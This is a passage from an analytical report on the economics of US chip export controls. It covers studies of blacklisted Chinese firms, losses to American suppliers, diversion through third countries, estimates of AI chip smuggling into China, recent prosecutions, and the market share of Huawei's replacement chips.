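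The null result does not show that the true effect is zero. Hayakawa and Yang had so few blacklisted firms that they followed them for only one year after the year of listing, and even the fall in assets was no longer significant when they used a second statistical method. Firms facing a presumption of denial also received more subsidies, which may be why they kept up their research. Those whose licences officials reviewed case by case built up their inventories. Neither subsidies nor inventories can keep growing indefinitely.

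Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners, if anything, patented more. This suggests that blacklisting harmed firms at least partly by ending collaborations, and that it did little harm to firms that had never depended on Americans. Firms with large patent portfolios also suffered less.

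The very large losses that Albertson and colleagues report come from only 149 of 1,227 blacklisted firms, because the rest lacked enough financial data. Each firm needed at least three years of figures after listing, so one that collapsed within two years would drop out of the sample. This weakens the conclusion that blacklisting shrinks firms without putting them out of business. The losses could also be overstated, because the data cannot show whether a blacklisted firm moved its business to a new company with a different name. If it did, its reported revenue would collapse while the same engineers carried on working under the new name. The suspended rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms was a response to this kind of evasion.

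Such transfers might help explain why assets fell by 36 percent in one study and 6 percent in the other. Hayakawa and Yang counted every publicly traded company in a blacklisted group as affected, so business that moved within the group would often have stayed in their figures. They also studied a much shorter period.

The findings on suppliers are more consistent. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the blacklisted fields and fell in fields that use technology from them. Together with the increase among Chinese suppliers after 2007, this suggests that a control can weaken the firms it names and strengthen the domestic companies that hope to sell to them. Chip controls would therefore hurt Chinese AI laboratories and help Chinese chip designers and toolmakers.

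### Why more patents need not mean equal products

A patent shows that an examiner considered an idea new, but not whether a factory can make the product, what it would cost, or how well it would work. Chipmakers also keep much of what they know secret instead of patenting it, including the machine settings that raise the share of working chips on a wafer.

Companies also file patents for reasons that have little to do with invention, such as blocking rivals or qualifying for subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang cite evidence of a boom in such strategic patenting in China from 2007 to 2011, especially among makers of telecoms equipment and computers. This boom came just after the 2007 rule, and electrical machinery was one of the two largest categories among controlled products but not among dropped ones. The boom might therefore account for some of the increase that Liu and colleagues attribute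 to the rule. However, they also found an increase in patents that the Chinese authorities later granted. Since Chinese law bars patents on anything already public abroad, that increase cannot consist mainly of copied foreign patents. But a Chinese company can still patent a process that it works out independently, even if a foreign rival has long used the same process in secret.

A fall in patents is also ambiguous, because a company that loses its foreign customers has less reason to pay for foreign patents, even if its engineers are inventing as much as ever. Partly for this reason, Cao and colleagues looked at domestic and foreign applications separately and weighted patents by how often later patents cite them.

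R&D spending has a simpler flaw because it measures effort rather than results. Suppose a firm used to buy a component for 10 million a year and now spends 50 million to develop its own. Its R&D spending has risen, but it has nothing it lacked before the control, and it may have taken the money from a more promising project. The firm would gain only if its version became cheaper or better, or could be sold to others.

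Measures of the product itself, such as Hanlon's waste figures for cotton, are more informative than patent counts. For chips, the closest equivalents would be the share of working chips per wafer, computing power per watt and the number of chips a factory ships. Chinese companies rarely publish these figures, which is one reason economists so often count patents instead.

### What American suppliers lost

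The same restrictions affect the companies that used to sell to China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, combines three US blacklists with a database of who supplies whom. It compares American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese firms with other American firms of similar size in the same industry.

The suppliers stopped selling to blacklisted customers, as the government intended. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years the suppliers did not find new customers to replace them, either in the United States or friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to similar firms. Blacklisted Chinese firms formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers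 outside the United States earned more.

Suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain when a customer was blacklisted, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. These figures reflect investors' estimates of future losses at the time of the announcement, so they could be too high or too low. The sample ends around the time of the October 2022 controls, so suppliers' failure to find new customers may not apply to AI chips, which have since been in short supply.

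Comparisons between suppliers can also mislead because firms choose how to respond to a blacklisting. In *Navigating Targeted Sanctions*, Bai and Li (2026) point out that American firms make this choice according to their resources: existing suppliers may stay or leave, and other firms may enter. If the firms that leave do worse than those that stay, the reason may be that they were already weaker.

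Controls on exports to Russia caused losses too. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses the 2014 restrictions as a natural experiment. American firms that had to stop selling certain goods to Russia also exported less of other goods, sold less to other countries and had smaller payrolls. After losing one market, a company may decide that exporting is no longer worth the fixed cost of lawyers and sales staff.

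The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) examined about thirty chip firms in 2024 and found no harm to their innovation. This is compatible with the New York study, in which Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in suppliers' capital spending. Firms can lose sales and cut jobs without cutting the investments their next products depend on. But the industry was growing fast, so healthy research budgets do not show how much the firms would have spent if they had also had the lost Chinese revenue. The same problem affects sales figures. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS commentary, reports that many American toolmakers were selling more to China than before, but said they would have sold far more if Chinese chipmakers had not begun to design out American tools.

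Defenders of controls accept that the losses are real but dispute their importance. In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the New York study's authors argues that what matters is American firms' position relative to their rivals. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei does little harm by itself but a lot if a foreign company makes the sale instead, because China still advances and the American firm loses ground. The argument is reasonable, and it implies that whether a control works depends largely on what foreign suppliers do.

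### Trade that took another route

That behaviour is visible in trade statistics. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, matched US restrictions on the chip industry with monthly exports of the same products from other countries. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking machines from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of the Dutch company ASML, which sold more machines to blacklisted Chinese firms until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted those sales.

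Such a rise could reflect lasting substitution or a temporary rush to stockpile. Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy machines early if they expected the Dutch and Japanese governments to join the controls, as both did in 2023. Stockpiling should be followed by a slump in purchases after that date, which would distinguish it from lasting substitution. In either case, the buyers got machines they might have been denied if the governments had imposed their controls at the same time.

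Russia offers a harder test, because most large Western economies and Japan restricted exports together after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan soon jumped. Customs records rarely show where a shipment ends up, so researchers compare goods Russia can still buy legally with goods it cannot. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) did this in *The Eurasian Roundabout* and found that exports of the banned goods to those three countries grew faster, which is hard to explain without resale to Russia. Still, the increase was much smaller than the fall in direct European sales to Russia, and China and Hong Kong became far more important routes.

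Detours seem to have replaced much of the lost trade, by value, in the goods that mattered most to the Russian army. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", mainly chips and other electronics, were only about 10 percent lower by value in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. But prices had risen steeply, so the quantity imported fell by more than that. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the average price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold to other countries. Russia's prices therefore rose by about 72 percent relative to those other buyers' prices (1.87 ÷ 1.09).

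If all battlefield goods had become 87 percent more expensive, a 10 percent fall in value would mean that Russia received about half as many of them (0.9 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different goods and years, but it shows how the same trade could look like an offset of nearly 90 percent when measured in dollars and less than 50 percent when measured in chips. Part of the price rise may also reflect better goods, as the Alchian-Allen effect would predict. In that case, the fall in quantity would overstate Russia's loss.

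The controls did hurt Russian companies. Egorov and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, combined Russian customs records with company accounts and found that the export bans reduced both imports and the performance of the firms that relied on those imports. A manufacturer with thin profit margins often can't absorb a 72 percent premium that an army may accept on a small part in an expensive missile.

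### How long a shortage lasts

These studies mostly measure an average effect over several years, which doesn't show whether the effect is growing or fading. The best month-by-month record of a market recovering from a supply control comes from illegal drugs. In 1995 American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked the drug's price and purity, as well as hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests.

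The control worked well at first. The price tripled and purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to the drug fell by half, and admissions for treatment by about a third. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels after about 18 months.

The study has no unaffected market for comparison, so it relies on timing. The changes were so sudden and large that few other explanations fit. The slow recovery is harder to attribute, because demand and policing could also have changed over 18 months. The authorities had removed particular suppliers, and producers eventually found others whose chemicals worked just as well. Buyers of advanced chips had no alternative supplier like this in 2022, so the methamphetamine figures are a poor guide to how long a chip shortage will last.

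They are more useful as a warning about what to measure. Purity took more than a year longer to recover than price did, so someone watching only the price would have declared the shortage over too early. Black-market chip prices could mislead in the same way. The price of a smuggled H100 might fall towards list price because supply has recovered, or because buyers have given up on large clusters, switched to rented machines or started accepting used cards without a warranty.

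## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Customs statistics do not record smuggled AI chips, so anyone estimating the trade has to start from the cases prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and guess how much they missed. The most detailed attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

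The controls' role in causing smuggling is much clearer than their role in Huawei's growth. A buyer who could order the same chip openly would have no reason to pay a smuggler, so practically all smuggled chips count towards the offset. The number of smuggled chips remains uncertain, as does the number of additional chips the controls kept out.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI first listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors or journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for 89 percent of that computing power, and the next largest involves about 10,000 chips.

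The largest case, at 141,000 H100-equivalents, concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. Prosecutors allege that a firm in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of them and that most went on to China. The second largest, at 111,000, concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's count of the servers at Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000 of them. The estimate is based on the remaining 50,000, which may have gone to China, though some may have been in storage or in transit.

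The researchers therefore discounted both cases. They allowed the Super Micro figure to vary between half and all of the alleged amount, and the Megaspeed figure between nothing and all of it. They also assumed that about 80 percent of what was left was accurate. Finally they divided by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, with a median of about 25 percent. Taking the midpoint of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

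(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The 30,000 stands for all the smaller cases. Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations with varying inputs instead of using midpoints, and got a median of 530,000 from this method. The shortcut is close enough to show how much depends on two of the inputs:

| Detection rate | No Megaspeed chips reached China | Half did | All did |
|---|---|---|---|
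| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 50% | 220,000 | 310,000 | 390,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has measured it for chips. The institute chose its rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. It reasonably argues for a higher rate than in the drug trade, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

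The share of schemes detected can also differ from the share of chips detected. If two schemes move 100,000 chips each and eight others move 5,000 each, investigators who find only the two large ones have detected 20 percent of the schemes but 83 percent of the chips. Dividing their 200,000 chips by 20 percent would give a million instead of the true 240,000. Large chip orders leave a long trail of invoices, loans and warranty records, so the institute's estimate could be too high for this reason. On the other hand, investigators were probably still working on many shipments from 2025 when the institute made its list, which could make the estimate too low.

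### Counting sellers in China

The second method starts with the chip sellers inside China, where the trade is legal. Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers were active in 2024, that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through them. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Adding the chips that buyers imported without a seller brings the total for 2024 to about 146,000. A few very large sellers could push the total much higher.

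The second method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period. The institute averaged the simulated results of the two methods to get 660,000. Averaging also made the interval narrower than either method gave alone. The narrower interval would be justified if the errors in the two methods were unrelated, but five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, and both methods rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

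Two earlier estimates are lower but within that range. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the number smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. In 2023 they had given even odds that the 2024 figure would exceed 12,500. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI converted all the figures to H100-equivalents (the medians do not add up exactly, because the distributions are skewed):

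| Year | Earlier estimate, with 90% interval | Epoch AI, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. ChinaTalk's figure started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS method. If journalists in 2024 misjudged how much a typical dealer sold, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

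Grunewald and Fist's only original data came from a search of three Chinese websites, where they found 132 listings for banned chips and servers. Among sellers who mentioned their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400. Those averages would imply around 100,000 chips across all the listings. Some listings were probably fake, and several dealers may have advertised the same stock, so the total is hardly better than a guess. The search is still good evidence of an open market.

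Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled. It assumed that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. That fits the theory that smugglers favour the best goods, though lawful buyers elsewhere were also moving to Blackwell.

How much of the controls' effect smuggling cancelled depends on how much computing power China would have had without them. The institute's percentages imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, of which China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million. If Chinese firms would have held 10 percent of the world total without controls, they were short by 1 million, and smuggling filled 66 percent of the gap. If they would have held 20 percent, they were short by 3.2 million, and smuggling filled 21 percent.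 The controls also encouraged some of China's own chip production, so they denied China more computing power than these gaps show, and smuggling replaced a smaller share of it. Assuming 20 percent instead of 10 changes the answer about as much as doubling or halving the smuggling estimate would, but this assumption gets far less attention.

The same amount of computing power is also less useful when the chips are scattered. Epoch AI compares its median estimate to the computing power of xAI, a leading American developer. But xAI can connect its chips into a few enormous clusters, while many of the Chinese orders that journalists traced were for 200 or 300 chips. Chips spread across such small groups can serve customers or train modest models, but they cannot easily train a frontier model.

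### What prosecutors have alleged and what defendants have admitted

The U.S. Department of Justice made the Super Micro case public in March 2026 in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, a manager in its Taiwan office, and a contractor. The $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian firm bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a figure on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

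The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The manager is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant.

On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, who is also at large. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connects the scheme to Megaspeed for the first time. Prosecutors now allege that the defendants obtained servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms. It cited a "significant risk"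 of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed says its business was lawful.

This new link makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It also means that some chips may have been counted twice. Epoch AI had counted the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases separately because Megaspeed did not seem to be the buyer in the first indictment. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Super Micro total, the total for all alleged cases would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. An overlap that large is unlikely, since Megaspeed seems to have bought mainly from other suppliers.

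More cases have followed. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* covers another indictment from March 2026 that involves Super Micro servers. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a company owner in California. At the same computing power per dollar as in the first case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

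Public records show far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments were worth about half of one percent of the purchases in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the trade, and this must be right, because they include only chips named in the documents. The counts are useful because they show who buys the chips. Most of the universities and institutes had links to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and a military laboratory may not need many chips.

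Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that such diversion was happening. On 1 December 2026 he arrived at a closed interview in Congress with a statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After eleven hours of questions he accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted, according to a congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His testimony makes it hard to dispute that smuggling occurs, but adds little about its scale. In the closed interview he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

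### The H20 ban as a test

The US restriction on the H20 chip, imposed in April 2025 and reversed in July, was close to an experiment on whether tighter rules increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips in China in those months, nearly $400 million of it through a single company. American prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers were diverted that same spring. Demand on the grey market seemed to drop when the ban ended.

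This evidence fits the claim that the ban drove buyers to smugglers, but nobody has good figures for the months before it. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 15,000 a month, compared with an average of 13,000 a month in its estimate for 2024. The two numbers are not comparable, because the first covers only sales that reporters found, while the second includes a large allowance for undetected ones. Epoch's higher total for 2025 doesn't settle the question either, because its researchers assumed that dealers could be much larger during the ban, so part of the increase comes from that assumption.

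Blackwell chips were also reaching customers in quantity at about the time of the H20 ban, and smugglers would have wanted them whether or not the H20 was legal. Most of the smuggled chips were not H20s. Before the ban, Chinese firms had spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. By the Financial Times's figures, smuggled chips cost about $23,000 per H100-equivalent.

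For a laboratory that wanted raw computing power, then, smuggled chips were a much better buy even while the H20 was legal. But the H20's fast memory suited it to running trained models, and buyers could get it openly and with a warranty. The customers most likely to turn to smugglers because of the ban were therefore companies that had been using H20s to run models for the public.

It is possible to estimate roughly how much of the ban's effect the grey market offset. If the earlier H20 imports were spread evenly over about 15 months, China lost about 44,000 H100-equivalents in three months without them, the same amount as the reported grey-market sales. If half of those sales would have happened without the ban, the offset was 50 percent, not counting any sales that reporters missed. But imports were probably uneven, because firms that expected a ban had reason to stock up, and those stocks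 would have softened the shortage.

The ban probably increased smuggling, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The period after July might have helped show this, but the Chinese government soon restricted H20 imports itself, so Chinese firms still could not buy the chip freely. It is unclear whether the grey market recovered.

The timing of the Super Micro scheme also suggests that the controls encouraged smuggling. American prosecutors say it began around October 2023, the month the Bureau of Industry and Security banned the A800 and H800. But this is only one scheme, and demand for AI chips was soaring everywhere that autumn.

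### What smuggled chips cost

Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Grunewald and Fist studied many of the same reports and concluded that smuggled chips were not much more expensive than legal chips in the United States and that delivery took weeks rather than months.

The prices in the orders behind these statements are more consistent than the conclusions. Three large orders for chips of roughly the H100's speed cost $103 million for 2,000, $230 million for 4,800 and $120 million for 2,400, or about $48,000 to $52,000 per chip. The premiums differ because the institute's table uses different legal prices. It lists about $25,000 per chip for the first order, which gives a premium of 106 percent, and $37,500 for the second, which gives 28 percent. The lower price may be for the chip alone and the higher one for a share of a complete server. If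 so, the premium on a server was nearer 30 percent than 100.

Even the smaller premium suggests that smugglers get some chips into China but that doing so is difficult or risky. Otherwise, competing dealers would bring the price down to the legal one plus shipping. At a premium of 30 percent, a fixed budget buys 77 percent as many chips as it would at the legal price. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". For a company in that position, the premium understates the damage, because the quantity it wants may not be for sale at any price.

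Global shortages complicate the comparison. In 2023 and 2024, buyers in many countries struggled to get H100s, and some would have paid well over Nvidia's price for quick delivery. The premium due to the control is therefore the smuggled price in China minus the resale price elsewhere on the same day, but published reports seldom include the resale price.

### Renting chips abroad

When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China if they were not on a sanctions list and did not use it for a prohibited purpose. The November rule requires a licence for chips for rentals above about 760 H100s' worth of power, while smaller rentals remain lawful on the same conditions.

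Estimates of smuggling leave this channel out, and there is little evidence of its size. Nvidia found 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, more than the 50,000 that were missing. If the chips found were as powerful on average as the missing ones, they were equivalent to about 190,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the institute's median estimate for all smuggling. That is an upper limit for Megaspeed's rentals to China, because the count does not show who was using the chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

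Some of this renting would happen without the controls. A Chinese company with customers in Indonesia would want some servers nearby because distance slows the service. Only the computing power that it would otherwise have installed in China counts toward the offset.

The November rule should make it hard to rent computing power on a very large scale without a licence. Chinese companies would need about 870 rentals just under the limit to match 660,000 H100-equivalents. Separate small rentals are of little use for training a frontier model, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication. They work much better for answering users' questions, since each question needs only a few chips.

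Renting has an advantage over smuggling for the United States because a government can end a rental within days, while smuggled chips keep working in China for years.

Lawful renting also makes smuggling harder to spot. Grunewald and Fist note that sales to Singapore rose sharply after the ban on the A800 and H800, reaching 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. They doubt that the region needed so many chips, given how few AI companies it had. But a data centre that rents to Chinese customers needs many chips even if there are few AI companies nearby, and sales figures may reflect where the customer is billed rather than where the chips go. A large order from Southeast Asia could be for a lawful rental business, a smuggling operation or both, as prosecutors seem to suspect of Megaspeed.

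### Enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security has few people to tell these apart. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and put the bureau's 2024 enforcement budget at $55 million. They estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases had made more than that in profit. Exporters know their customers better than the bureau does, but they have a reason not to look too closely, because they commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that Huang told senators chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

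Warehouse visits have not made up for this. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants prepared thousands of non-working replica servers to show inspectors when the real ones had already left for China.

Grunewald and Fist would rather have the chips report their location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message to which only that chip can respond, and measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A response from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

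Such checks could reveal a missing shipment within days and would help replace the guess about detection rates with a count. But a chip that stops responding might be broken, switched off or in China, so officials would still have to investigate. The checks also would not detect rentals, since a chip in Malaysia would pass even if customers in Shanghai were using it. And many chips already in China may never run the necessary software.

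Nvidia has introduced a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the system helps detect and prevent smuggling, but he gave no results and added that no company could stop the trade alone. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in December 2026 that the administration had not adopted new rules of its own against chip smuggling.

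Fast enforcement may matter as much as technology. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped supplying the company in June. The department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, almost a year and a half later, which is about how long it takes for the speed of Nvidia's chips to double. A blacklisting that late can stop new purchases and repairs, but by then the missing chips will have done much of their most valuable work.

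Smugglers might find other routes after a crackdown, as methamphetamine producers found other suppliers. The universities that C4ADS studied were still obtaining restricted chips in January 2026, seven months after Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, though only in small numbers. Large networks should be harder to replace, because they need contacts at a server maker and enough credit to order thousands of machines. If two networks moved most of the chips, the arrests and blacklisting could reduce the trade considerably. But those two may dominate the list only because investigators happened to find them, in which case others as large could still be operating.

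## China's replacements for American chips

Chinese companies that cannot get the American chips they want are increasingly buying Chinese ones. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent, according to figures from IDC, a market research firm, in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and took 28 percent of the market. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, T-Head (part of Alibaba), Cambricon, Kunlunxin (part of Baidu) and Hygon, had 19 percent between them.

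China's market totaled about 2 million chips, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC's growth figures imply that Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 while those of other suppliers, nearly all Chinese, rose by about 640,000, more than offsetting Nvidia's decline in units.

Other firms' estimates differ widely. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, ABC News those of the brokerage Bernstein, and Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, those of the research firm TrendForce:

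| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nvidia 55%, Huawei about 20% | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% (first half) |
| Bernstein | Nvidia and Huawei about 40% each | Nvidia 8%, Huawei 50% (forecast) |
| TrendForce | All foreign suppliers 34% | All foreign suppliers 21% (forecast) |

The firms may be counting different things, such as chips, servers or sales revenue, and may treat smuggled chips differently, but they agree that Nvidia's share is falling fast.

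### From chips to computing power

IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The computing power of Nvidia's shipments depends heavily on the mix, because an H20 has about 15 percent of the computing speed of an H100, an H200 has about the same speed as an H100, and a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put the average Huawei chip at 0.59 of an H100, so Huawei's 572,000 chips come to about 340,000 H100-equivalents.

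| If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were | H100-equivalents | Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | 100,000 | 3.3 times |
| H200s | 680,000 | One-half |
| B200s | 1,700,000 | One-fifth |

Huawei's share of chips shipped in China can understate its position there as well as overstate it. If Nvidia shipped mostly H20s and other cut-down products, Huawei had already overtaken it in computing power.

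But the controls determine which Nvidia chips China can buy, so a better way to judge how much Huawei has replaced is to compare its chips with those Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s each. It takes six to seven Huawei chips to replace one of them. At that rate, the 640,000 extra chips from Nvidia's rivals would match fewer than 100,000 of Nvidia's, even if all were as fast as Huawei's. Most of the smaller suppliers' chips are slower.

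ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing power available to Chinese companies from every source:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Chinese chips provide about a third of the total and half of what is inside the country. The rental figure is the least certain, and the count is based on makers' claims about how Chinese chips perform.

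### Training and everyday use

How well a Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia chip also depends on the job. Training a model, or reading a user's question, takes many calculations for each number the chip fetches from memory, so arithmetic speed matters most. Writing an answer is different, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each word or part of a word. A chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can go through 100 gigabytes of weights at most 40 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. (Operators serve many users with each pass, which spreads the cost.)

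Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's new Ascend 950DT, which it assumes will cost about $20,000. The B300 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast and reads memory twice as fast. Per dollar, it offers 3.4 times the arithmetic speed but the same memory speed. The difference between these two measures may explain why some analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200, while Epoch AI puts its arithmetic speed at half that of an H100. Nvidia's H20 also sold so well because it has fast memory, even though its arithmetic is slow.

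Chinese chips have done better at running models than at training them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had trained its best-known earlier models, V3 and R1, mostly on H800s and H20s, according to *The H20 Problem* from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nvidia had sold those chips to China legally. The success of V3 and R1 is therefore better evidence of gaps in the early American rules than of the quality of Chinese hardware.

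In 2025, Huawei trained a large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers have started to train some other models on Chinese chips, and that Chinese chips already run some of the country's best open-weight models. But Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models in July 2026, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

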